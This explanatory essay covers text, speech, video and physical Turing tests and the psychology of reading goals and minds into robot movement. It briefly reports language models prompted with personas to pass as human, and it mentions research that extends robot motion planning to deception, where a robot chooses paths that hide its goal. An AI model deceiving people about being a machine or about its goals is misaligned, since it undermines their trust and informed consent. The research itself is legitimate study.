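# Why people see minds in robots, and how a Turing test based on physical interaction works

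## The written Turing test and what changes when the machine has a body

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its behaviour. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the first one in 1950. In his version, the judge types questions to a hidden partner and sees only the typed replies. A robot's body gives the judge far more evidence. When handing a robot a package, the judge can see its arm rise, feel it pull, and notice whether it waits for them to let go and whether it drops the package. Some of this evidence, such as metal fingers, identifies the robot before the test starts.

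A robot is an embodied system, a machine that senses and acts in the physical world through a body. Self-driving cars are also embodied systems, but chatbots are not. Turing's typed game is called the Text Turing test. In a Physical Turing test, the question is whether a machine's bodily behaviour, or the physical work it leaves behind, can pass for a human's.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead and may describe a woman's haircut if asked about his hair. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which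 he believed "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

The answers had to be typewritten so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator, who also could not see or touch the players. Turing set these rules because he wanted a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, even if someone invented a perfect one, and he did not want a machine to lose for its failure to "shine in beauty competitions". The players could boast about their strength as much as they liked, because the interrogator could not demand a practical demonstration.

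The written test still covered a broad range of abilities. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and a sum. The player takes about thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the mistake, but it suits the game, since he says elsewhere in the paper that slow and inaccurate arithmetic is a sign of a human.

The typed channel hides what the players look like, and it also stops them from doing anything except type. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted the first restriction but objected to the second. Harnad (2008) argued in *The Annotation Game* that Turing should have separated appearance from performance and counted bodily skills as performance. His Total Turing Test would require a candidate to match people in everything they can do, in words and in the physical world.

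Turing's pass mark is the comparison with the man and the woman, with no percentage or time limit. He also made a forecast, which people often mistake for the rules. He expected that by about 2000 a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

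### Where the written test stands

Language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, have passed the written Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026) describe the experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, having released the first results in 2025. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They produced 1,023 usable games.

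Some of the models received a "persona" prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others were told little more than that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. As a check on the judges, the experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on hand-written rules. The table shows each machine's win rate, which is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

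| Machine | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 with a persona did better than the people it played against. The fifteen-minute games came later, in response to the complaint that five minutes is too short. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

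How impressive this is depends on the threshold. If Turing's forecast were the threshold, a machine would need to fool 30% of interrogators, which GPT-4.5 would do even without its persona. Jones and Bergen used 50%. Turing's own comparison requires knowing how often men fool interrogators when they pretend to be women, which almost no one has measured. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) measured it in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Their interrogators correctly identified the man and the woman in 16 of 37 games, so the men won 57% of the time. That figure is rough because there were so few games, and it comes from a different group of people, but GPT-4.5's 73% is well above it.

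Temtsin and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about machines. They removed the time limit, ran the games in supervised rooms at a New Zealand university, and found that interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. They suggest that short time limits may explain other researchers' positive results, but this seems doubtful, because their own analysis found no effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right, and Jones and Bergen's models still passed at fifteen minutes. The difference more likely comes from the model and its prompt. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and its prompt told it to write in formal language, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that worked in San Diego.

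A newer model has also passed with no time limit. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) ran the game in Finnish. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The model had written its own role prompt, but the experimenters helped it by matching the length of its answers to the human's.

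With the generic version of the test largely settled, some researchers have made it harder. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked whether a machine can pass for a particular person among people who know them. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages. Interrogators preferred the system to a friend imitating that researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and preferred the real researcher to the system in 13 of 20. Both samples are tiny, and neither result differs reliably from chance.

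### What the judges were going on

The verdicts in these experiments depend heavily on what the judges already believed about machines. In San Diego, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of those who took ELIZA for a human explained that an AI would never be so rude. In Finland, judges treated colloquial spelling and word forms as a sign of a human author. They gave that reason in 23 rounds and were right in only 2, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially. A machine can be judged human more often than real people are because, as Jones and Bergen conclude, the test measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI.

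Asking about bodily life mostly fails to expose a machine that has no body. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective in San Diego, probably because the models were trained on many descriptions of things like wind on someone's face. When Finnish judges looked for signs that a player had senses and a physical location, they were right no more often than they were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen mention an exception, an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Still, a typed question about the body can only be answered with a typed description, which language models are good at producing.

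Using speech instead of text has made more difference. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech. Volunteers held short conversations with them in a studio, and 397 other people listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human. The researchers evened out the pauses and volume and discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, which helped the systems somewhat. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

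The systems' delivery gave them away. Raters scored them near human level for logic and for remembering the conversation, but marked them down for flat rhythm, misplaced stress and a lack of "um"s and breaths. Turing had answers typed to remove vocal cues like these. The experiment is not strictly comparable to the written one, since the judges could not ask anything and the systems date from 2025.

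The gap may be closing. In October 2026 the American company Tavus said that 26 of 54 people (48%) had taken its new video-call system for a real person after a one-minute call, according to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026). The company said the rate for its previous system was 2.4%. But a video-call system still cannot interact with people physically, such as by taking a package from someone.

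### Three things to judge about a robot

In the written Turing test, the judge decides almost nothing except whether the other party is a human or a machine. Testing a robot involves three separate questions, and you can infer surprisingly little about the others from a good answer to one.

One is what people believe about the robot. Someone who sees it reach for the package may say that it wants the package, or that it has noticed them. This is mind attribution, which means explaining or predicting something's behavior by crediting it with goals, beliefs, feelings or intentions. It is closely related to anthropomorphism, the wider habit of treating non-human things as if they had human characteristics, such as giving a vacuum cleaner a name and a gender. People can do both while knowing that the thing is a machine. Mind attribution is not always a mistake. Thinking "It is trying to get past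 me" may help someone predict where a delivery robot will go next, whether or not the robot is really trying to do anything.

Another question is what the robot can do, such as whether it can hold a package without crushing it, carry it upstairs, and do the same with a wet or heavy one. The answer doesn't depend on what people think of the robot. A warehouse arm may do the job all day without anyone thinking it has a mind, and people may see a mind in a robot with large, friendly eyes even if it drops every second box.

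The last is whether anyone can tell the robot from a human, which is what a Turing test measures. Harnad also distinguishes, in Turing's original game, between whether two candidates can do the same things and whether the way they do them reveals which is the machine. A robot could hand over packages flawlessly and still be identified every time because it moves at a perfectly constant speed.

The three differ most when a person is secretly at the controls. Teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, has ordinary uses, but a smooth performance may then demonstrate the operator's skill and be very little evidence of what the robot's software can do. Researchers sometimes use this deliberately in a Wizard of Oz study, named after the man behind the curtain in the story. A hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous, which lets the researchers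 see how people would treat a machine more capable than any the researchers could build.

Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025), in *React to This (RTT)*, ran a Turing test based on physical interaction, using animated characters on a large television. Twenty adults spent a minute with each of six characters, including a penguin, a robot and a banana. They were told that all six were autonomous, but a human operator controlled every movement through a camera that tracked the operator's face and upper body. Nine of the twenty believed afterwards that the characters ran entirely on their own, so they had mistaken human reactions for a machine's, the reverse of the usual mistake in a Turing test.

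### A family of tests

"Physically grounded Turing test" is a loose name for a family of tests, not a standard procedure. The tests differ in what they hide from the judge, what they compare the machine with and what counts as a pass. In the test Zhang and colleagues propose, a judge interacts with a character for a minute, without words, and then decides whether a person is controlling it. An autonomous character passes if most judges think a person is in control. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* describes an "embodied Turing test" that requires AI models to deal with the physical world as skilfully as their living counterparts do. This test measures a model's ability more than whether it can be mistaken for a living thing.

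Physical Turing tests vary because designers have to choose what to hide from the judge. Turing could hide a player's whole body with a wall and a teleprinter and still test everything he wanted to. A robot's body is part of what is being tested, so the designer can't hide all of it, but a judge who can see the robot may decide at once from its looks. Designers can put the robot behind a screen so that the judge feels only its hand, show its movements without its surface, build it to look like a person, conceal who is operating it, or keep the judge out of the room until the work is finished. Each option leaves the judge with different evidence, so a robot that passes one test may not pass another.

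## How people read goals and intentions from movement

People see goals, moods and quarrels in the movements of plain shapes with no face or limbs, and they often agree on what they saw. A judge who can see a robot's movement but not its surface therefore still has a lot of information.

### Heider and Simmel's film

The best-known evidence is a film about two and a half minutes long, described in Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). It shows a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc, and a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the triangles and disc from cardboard and shifted them slightly between exposures so that they seemed to move by themselves. The triangles collide several times while the disc goes into the rectangle. The large triangle follows it in, the small one opens the door, and the disc comes out.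 Finally the small triangle and the disc leave the screen, and the large triangle hits the walls of the rectangle until they break. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary because they thought a purely geometrical one would be too hard to follow.

Three groups of undergraduate women each watched the film twice. The 34 women in the first group were asked simply to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. The remaining woman described the film in geometric terms, but near the end she called the large triangle "he".

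The 36 women in the second group were told to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear, and half told a story about two men fighting over a woman. The instructions explain why these women saw people, but not why nearly all of them picked the same bully. Heider and Simmel attributed that agreement to details of the movement. The large triangle hits more often than the small one, drives it backwards, and keeps hitting it after it has stopped moving. Even women who thought the other two shapes had provoked the large triangle saw it as a bully.

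The third group, of 44 people, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied widely. They included a prisoner and an executioner, a couple arguing over a child, and a man struggling with Fate. The shapes and their paths were the same, so much of the second group's agreement must have come from the order of events.

Viewers' interpretations in these experiments could not be right or wrong, because cardboard has no intentions, and Heider and Simmel said they were not studying correctness. But there is usually a right answer to which object a robot arm is heading for, and someone standing next to the arm may need to know it.

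### What makes a moving shape look like an agent

The film combines many cues that later researchers have tried to separate. One is motion that starts without a push. In the experiments in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* (2006), observers rated how alive a moving target looked, and they gave lower ratings when a collision with a paddle seemed to cause its motion. These ratings also tracked ratings of how intentional the target's movement was. The paper concludes that seeing something as alive may require crediting it with at least a minimal mind.

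Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman reported in 2000 that a single dot crossing a screen looks more alive the more sharply it turns or speeds up partway. Nothing visible causes the change, so people tend to assume the dot caused it.

Another cue is efficiency. Infants cannot describe a film, so psychologists show them one repeatedly until they lose interest, then change something and time how long they look. A longer look suggests that the change surprised them. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method with an animation of a ball that jumps over an obstacle and comes to rest beside another ball. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes the animation in detail. Once the infants had grown used to it, the researchers removed the obstacle and showed two new versions, one in which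 the ball made the same jump over nothing and one in which it went straight to the second ball.

The straight path was the new movement, so infants who responded only to novelty should have looked longer at it. The 12-month-olds instead looked longer at the familiar jump, and 9-month-olds later did the same. In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the start, so the first jump served no purpose. Infants who watched that version did not show the preference. Infants seem to have expected the ball to take an efficient route to its goal, but only after seeing it behave efficiently.

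Infants can also work out a goal without seeing it reached. Csibra reports an animation in which a small ball passes through a narrow gap between two barriers and a big ball, too large to fit, goes around them and continues in the same direction. Both then leave the screen. When the researchers widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. When they showed the end of the chase, infants looked longer if the big ball rolled past the small one instead of stopping beside it.

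Infants also take efficiency into account when they watch people. Most fourteen-month-olds who see an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead copy the movement. Only a minority copy it if the adult's hands are busy holding a blanket around her shoulders. Her busy hands give her a reason to use her head, and the infants, whose hands are free, have no such reason.

In the infant animations, efficiency mattered more than self-started motion. Csibra found that infants were more likely to see a goal when an object moved by itself, but they did not need to see what had set it moving. His conclusion was also more modest than the 1995 title suggests. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Csibra thinks the infants used something simpler, which he calls the teleological stance.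 They related the movement, the surroundings and the end state to one another without attributing any beliefs. If he is right, someone can see that a robot is heading for a cup without assuming that it has any thoughts about the cup.

Pursuit is a fourth cue, and adults are good at seeing it when the chaser heads directly for its target. In experiments published in 2009, Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl used displays in which one moving shape, the "wolf", pursues another, the "sheep", among distractors. They varied the "chasing subtlety", which is how far the wolf may stray from the direct line to the sheep. At zero degrees the wolf always heads straight for the sheep, while at 30 degrees it can head anywhere up to 30 degrees to either side of that line.

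In one version, the viewer steers the sheep and has to escape the wolf. The magazine Yale Scientific reports that a moderately subtle wolf was the most dangerous. It gains on the sheep before the viewer notices it, whereas a direct wolf is easy to spot and avoid, and a very subtle one rarely catches anything. Viewers also escaped more easily when the shapes were arrowheads pointing the way they were moving than when the arrowheads pointed sideways or at random, so a visible front helps people see a chase.

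Spotting a chase still takes effort. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* compared searching a display for a chase with searching it for objects of the same colour. Each extra object slowed the search for a chase about twice as much as it slowed the colour search. Heider and Simmel's viewers had only three moving shapes to look at, which probably made their impressions seem more automatic than they would be in a busy room.

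### Working backwards from movement to goal

These cues have something in common. Going around a wall, or heading straight for a fleeing ball, is what an agent would do if it had a certain goal and took a sensible route to it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Planning goes from a goal to a series of movements. The observer does the reverse, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

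P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is how likely a goal is, given the movement so far. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer works out the right side for every possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. P(movement | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to move this way, assuming that agents move efficiently. The model gives every step a penalty, which is larger for a diagonal step because it covers more ground. The agent usually takes the route with the smallest total penalty but sometimes makes a mistake, and an adjustable number sets how often.

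Baker and colleagues tested the model on 16 people from MIT's pool of volunteers. They watched a dot move through a simple maze, 17 squares by 9, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 clips paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. A second group of 16 saw longer paths and judged which goal the dot was heading for at an earlier point.

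The researchers compared people's ratings with the predictions of three versions of the model, which differ in the goals they allow, and of a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards. The table shows the correlation between each set of predictions and the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Prediction method | Judging during the movement | Judging in retrospect |
|---|---|---|
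| Inverse planning, goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Simple rule, latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Inverse planning, one goal with possible stops on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Inverse planning, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Inverse planning's correlation of 0.97 is only slightly higher than the simple rule's 0.96. On most clips the two predict nearly the same thing, because something heading for A is usually moving towards A. The better evidence for inverse planning comes from a few clips where they disagree. In these clips the wall has a gap, but the dot goes around the wall anyway, and its latest steps fit A and B equally well. The simple rule therefore rates A and B about equally likely, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. To reach that answer, they had to consider the whole path and also a path the dot did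 not take.

But when the dot then turned towards B, people switched their judgement to B at once. The model with one fixed goal still gave A the higher probability, which is one reason it did badly.

The study does not show how people decide that something has a goal in the first place. The researchers told the first group that the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal, and the second group that the aliens generally moved towards goals. The model also assumes that each dot has a goal. Its probabilities for A, B and C must add up to 1, so even a dot drifting at random gets a most likely goal. Baker and colleagues suggest extending the model to also infer whether something is an agent at all.

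### When the mover does not plan like a person

Inferences about a robot's goals are weakest at P(movement | goal), because an observer has to estimate how the robot would move if it had a given goal, and most people can only go by how a person would move. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanoid Factors* that robot controllers typically optimise for things like efficiency, torque (turning force at the joints) or smoothness, and that robots lack the limits of human nerves and muscles. A route that puts little load on a robot's motors can look like a strange detour to someone watching its hand.

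Suppose there are two cups on a table, and a robot arm has to swing left to free its elbow before it can reach the cup on the right. A person at the table sees the hand go left and infers that the robot wants the cup on the left. They reason correctly, but from a wrong assumption about how much effort each movement takes the robot. Someone who has worked with the arm for a week may read the same swing correctly. A person who decides that the robot is erratic will also avoid the mistake, but will learn very little from its movements.

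People can also make the opposite mistake and see thought or purpose where there is none. A robot that freezes because its software has stalled may appear to be thinking, and one that circles a table because it has lost track of its position may appear to be looking for something. Even an observer who applies Bayes' rule correctly will reach the wrong explanation if the true one is not among those they consider.

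A judge in a Physical Turing test who sees purpose in a movement has learned little about whether a person is controlling it, because a moving cardboard triangle can give the same impression.

### Robots that reveal their goals

If observers work backwards from movement to goal, a robot can take this into account when planning its movements. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two qualities that roboticists had often treated as one. Legibility is how well an observer can infer a robot's goal early in its movement. Predictability is how well the movement matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal.

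The two can conflict. When a robot hand reaches for the left of two bottles that stand side by side, you expect it to move in a straight line if you know its target. If you don't, a straight line may keep you guessing for some time, while a path that bulges out to the left shows you the target sooner.

Some arithmetic shows how this works. Put the hand at (0, 0), bottle A at (−3, 4) and bottle B at (3, 4), so that each is 5 units away. Assume that cost equals distance and that both bottles seem equally likely at the start. The model treats a costly path as less likely than a cheap one, and the likelihood falls exponentially with the extra cost. For a hand that has reached some point Q, it gives:

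P(A | path so far) ∝ exp(−[length so far + distance from Q to A]) / exp(−[distance from start to A]) × P(A)

The top of the fraction covers the whole trip to A through Q, and the bottom covers the best possible trip to A. The formula for B is the same with B in place of A. Here the length so far, the distances from the start and the prior probabilities are equal for both bottles, so they cancel and only the remaining distances matter.

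Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (−1.5, 2), 2.5 units from A and about 4.92 from B. The probability of A is therefore exp(−2.5) / [exp(−2.5) + exp(−4.92)], or about 0.92. If the hand instead passes through (−2.5, 2), it is about 2.06 units from A and 5.85 from B, and the probability of A rises to about 0.98. This detour raises the odds in favour of A from about 11 to 1 to about 44 to 1, but lengthens the whole path only from 5 to 5.26 units.

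| Hand passes through | P(A) at that point | Length of whole path |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, 2), the straight path | 0.92 | 5.00 |
| (−2.5, 2), exaggerated | 0.98 | 5.26 |
| (−4, 2), wildly exaggerated | 0.99 | 6.71 |

The exact probabilities depend on how strongly the observer expects the robot to avoid extra distance. The detour also makes the movement less predictable. In this model, someone who knows the hand is going to A would consider the middle path about three-quarters as likely as the straight one.

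Dragan and colleagues score a movement's legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal over the whole movement. They give more weight to early moments because a hint that comes just before the hand touches the bottle is of little use.

The user study used videos of a dot, a two-armed robot and a person, each reaching for one of two targets by a predictable path or a legible one. To measure legibility, viewers had to stop the video once they felt sure of the target and then name it. The results supported the models and confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. A planner that always chooses the shortest path will therefore sometimes leave people unsure of the target for longer than necessary.

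By the formula, more exaggeration is always better, but a person who sees a hand veer off to (−4, 2), as in the last row of the table, may conclude that it is going for something else or that it is broken. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limited how far the path could depart from what an observer would expect. When they tested paths on people with no experience of the robot, exaggeration made the goal significantly easier to read up to that limit, but beyond it people found the movement confusing and were significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

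Videos are a fairly easy test, because the viewer has nothing else to do. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested such movements in a task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that predictable and legible movement improved performance, made the collaboration more fluent, and raised people's ratings of trust and comfort. The thesis also extends the mathematics to deception, where a robot calculates which path hides its goal instead of which path reveals it soonest.

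None of this requires the robot to move like a human. A bulging path may be easy to read because people would take it only if they wanted to be understood. Whether a movement looks human is a separate question, which viewers judge directly in the Motion Turing Test.

### Timing and hesitation

The calculation above uses only the shape of a path. A hand can follow the same path quickly, slowly or with a pause in the middle, and people also draw inferences from this timing.

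Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, studied how players' intentions affect their hand movements in *Geister*, a board game in which each player has good and evil ghosts and the opponent can't see which are which. Players want to keep their good ghosts and have the opponent capture the evil ones, so they can make the same move with opposite intentions. The researchers tracked the wrists of four men as they played and measured 29 forward moves. The players paused for less time before letting go of good ghosts than evil ones. They also tended to place good ghosts more slowly and pull the hand back faster, though the evidence for these two differences was weaker.

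The researchers then programmed a small robot arm to move a piece along the same path with seven timings. Ten people watched the arm and rated it. Pausing longer before lifting the piece made the arm seem more intelligent, and withdrawing the hand faster made it seem more alive. When the same people watched the movements on video, neither effect was statistically significant.

The researchers had separately asked eight men to move a piece in a way that showed they wanted the opponent to take it, and most of them paused longer before lifting it. When the robot did the same, observers saw the pause as a sign of intelligence. So a robot can copy a human signal accurately and still give people a different impression from the one the human intended.

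This result is only suggestive. Six changes in timing, each rated on seven scales, make 42 comparisons. The live robot produced two differences that pass the usual 5% threshold, about as many as would be expected by chance alone.

Liu and colleagues looked at the timing of a full humanoid, the Unitree G1, using Fitts' law. This is a well-established regularity in human movement: pointing at something takes longer when it is farther away or smaller. For movements that need precision, the formula is

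movement time = a + b × log₂(2D / W)

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The robot held a pencil and had to bring the tip into a square 2 cm wide from 20, 30, 40 or 50 cm away. On the formula's logarithmic scale, the difficulty rises from about 4.3 at the shortest distance to about 5.6 at the longest.

A human operator guided the robot's arm to the target by hand, as fast as possible, 99 times. Fitts' law accounted for 74% of the variation in how long these movements took. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate them. In a simulator, the network's movements still followed the law moderately well, with 60% of the variation accounted for. On the real robot, the movements no longer followed it. Stiffening the arm's joints helped the robot reach the target more often but did not restore the human timing.

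The robot also often reached the square and then circled or wavered around it instead of stopping, both in the simulator and in reality. Liu and colleagues suspect the training method caused this, because it penalised large errors heavily but gave the network little to learn from once the robot was close. They say the robot "hovers indecisively" and argue that a person could not work with it properly. An engineer who recorded only whether the pencil reached the square could miss this problem.

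The experiment is narrower than that argument. It involved one robot, one operator and one task, and the network ran without feedback from the robot's sensors, which made drifting more likely. The human benchmark came from a person pushing a robot's arm, and the timing of that movement may differ from that of a person pointing with their own arm. Nobody was asked to watch the robot and say what they thought it was doing, so the experiment did not test whether people would take the wavering for indecision, though that seems plausible given the intentions they see in moving triangles.

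## What leads people to credit a robot with a mind

The same person may say that a delivery robot wants to get past them and, a minute later, that its battery is flat. Psychologists have proposed several factors that make people more likely to describe a robot as having wants and beliefs, including its face, its faults and the observer's loneliness. They disagree about whether people who talk this way think the robot really has a mind.

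### Three ways to predict a robot

Dennett's intentional stance is one of three strategies he described for predicting what something will do. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) explain all three in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* The strategies are easy to apply to a single robot, such as a delivery robot that is rolling down a hospital corridor towards the pharmacy when someone leaves a trolley in its way.

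From the physical stance, you would predict the robot's next movement from the laws of physics, using the charge in its battery, the current in its circuits and the friction under its wheels. This should work in principle, but no one could finish the calculation in time. From the design stance, you would rely on what its makers built it to do. If you know that it brakes when a sensor detects something within half a metre, you can predict that it will stop short of the trolley. Drivers do the same when they press the brake pedal without knowing how the brakes work.

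From the intentional stance, you would predict that the robot will turn back because it wants to reach the pharmacy, has noticed that the corridor is blocked and knows another way round. You don't need to know anything about its sensors or software.

This prediction can be right even if the robot has no beliefs. The prediction only requires the robot to do roughly what a sensible agent with the same information would do, and it does so because engineers gave it a destination, a map and a program for choosing routes. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, quotes Dennett's remark that his definition "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict behaviour. People who think the robot has a mind and people who think it has none can therefore use the same reasoning to predict that it will turn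 back, though they may differ in other ways, such as how they feel about shutting it in a cupboard.

The resemblance can also break down. If a wheel jams and the robot goes round in circles, knowing how its wheels work might help explain this, but asking what it wants won't. If it tips over at the top of the stairs, physics is enough to explain the fall. Marchesi and colleagues think people switch between stances according to which works best. For example, a phone's owner may treat its beep as just a signal that a message has arrived, but ask its voice assistant why it is so stupid when it gives a wrong answer.

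### When people see a mind

Dennett described what crediting a robot with beliefs involves, but not when people will do it. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that this depends on three factors.

One reason people credit a robot with a mind is that they so easily draw on what they know about humans. They learn about themselves and other people early and in great detail, so they apply that knowledge to unfamiliar things, especially things that look or move like a person. A human-like face on a robot encourages this, and so does moving at a human pace, just as a hummingbird seems more thoughtful in slow motion.

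The second factor is the wish to explain and predict what is going on, which psychologists call effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company, or sociality motivation. People who lack human contact should be quicker to find company in a machine. Both motives belong to the observer, so two people may disagree about whether the same robot has a mind, and one person may change their view after a lonely week or an alarming malfunction.

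Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, describes several experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2010 on whether wanting to predict how something will behave leads people to see a mind in it. They first asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much the computers seemed to have minds. People with less reliable computers were more likely to see minds in them. This is only a correlation, and people who already think of their computer as wilful may remember more of its faults.

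In three further studies, the researchers varied how predictably gadgets and robots behaved. Participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. When people considered these, brain scans also showed more activity in areas associated with thinking about minds.

Unpredictable gadgets differ from predictable ones in how they behave as well as in how much people want to understand them, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of that motive. Another experiment changed only the motive. Everyone watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to predict what it would do. The paid group rated the robot as more human-like.

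Thinking of a machine in human terms also makes people feel they understand it. The researchers showed participants films of moving shapes, a puppy, an alarm clock on wheels and a humanoid robot, and told them to describe two in human terms and two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. Whether they actually could is unknown, and Waytz accepts that the feeling of control may be an illusion.

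Controlling an object can make people less likely to see a mind in it. Waytz describes a 2003 experiment by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson in which an electromagnet moved some marbles. People who operated the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while people who had no control over it did so significantly more often. An engineer who can start and stop a robot arm may therefore see less of a mind in it than a visitor who is only watching.

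This seems at odds with the infants in Gergely and Csibra's experiments, who saw a goal in a ball only after it had moved efficiently. But working out which goal something has is different from looking for a mind in it. Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010), in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, give the example of a car that lurches forward when the driver brakes and so seems to have a mind of its own. The lurch gives the driver little idea of what the car's goal might be, but it does give her something to explain, and she may settle on stubbornness. If so, a fault could make a robot seem to have more of a mind while making its next movement harder to predict.

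### What kind of mind

People judge minds along two dimensions rather than one. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed this in 2007 with 2,399 completed online surveys comparing the mental capacities of characters such as a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, a robot and the respondent. They called one dimension "experience", which covers capacities such as hunger, pain and fear, and the other "agency", which covers self-control, morality and memory.

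Clark and Fischer (2023) report in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that the robot scored low on experience and moderate on agency. *Mind Perception in HRI* adds that the robot scored higher on agency than the dog, the frog and the chimpanzee, but tied with God for last place on experience.

To predict the hospital robot's route, people need to credit it only with agency. They have to suppose that it remembers the corridors and can plan, but not that being late bothers it. So a person who says the robot "knows" another way round may firmly deny that it can suffer. A researcher who asks only whether the robot has a mind will not find out whether the person was thinking of its ability to plan or its ability to feel.

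Robots that hold conversations raise the question of whether they have opinions. A robot that speaks through a language model can give a view on almost anything, even the flavor of a soup it can't taste, but people may not take that view as the robot's own opinion. Sakamoto and colleagues found in an earlier study of a very human-looking android that people's willingness to credit it with opinions was related to what they thought its senses could do. *Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots* (2025) extends that work with two more factors, whether people see the robot as a tool or a companion and how much they know about robots. If the link with the senses holds for newer robots, adding a camera or a microphone could affect how people take a robot's words, even if the words stay the same.

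### Measuring it in people who look at robots

Marchesi and colleagues designed a questionnaire called InStance to measure how readily people take the intentional stance towards the humanoid robot iCub. It has 34 scenes of three photographs each, showing iCub grasping, pointing or looking at things. Each scene comes with a mechanical explanation of what iCub is doing, which refers to something such as calibration or a malfunction, and a mental one, which refers to something such as curiosity or a desire. Respondents move a slider towards the explanation they find more plausible, which gives a score from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental).

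The average among 106 Italian speakers was 41, slightly on the mechanical side. Marchesi and colleagues stress that this is significantly above 0, but the scale has no negative numbers, so the average would be above 0 even if only a few people moved the slider a little way from the mechanical end.

The differences between scenes are better evidence that people sometimes prefer a mental explanation. Average scores ranged from 10 to 78. Nine of the 34 scenes scored above 50, and eight of those showed a person with the robot. Based on the published averages, the 13 scenes with people scored about 50 on average and the other 21 about 35. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that social and solitary scenes did not differ, but their analysis tested whether respondents' answers to the social scenes rose and fell together, not whether those scenes scored higher. The scenes also differed in what the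 robot was doing, so the presence of a person may not explain the higher scores.

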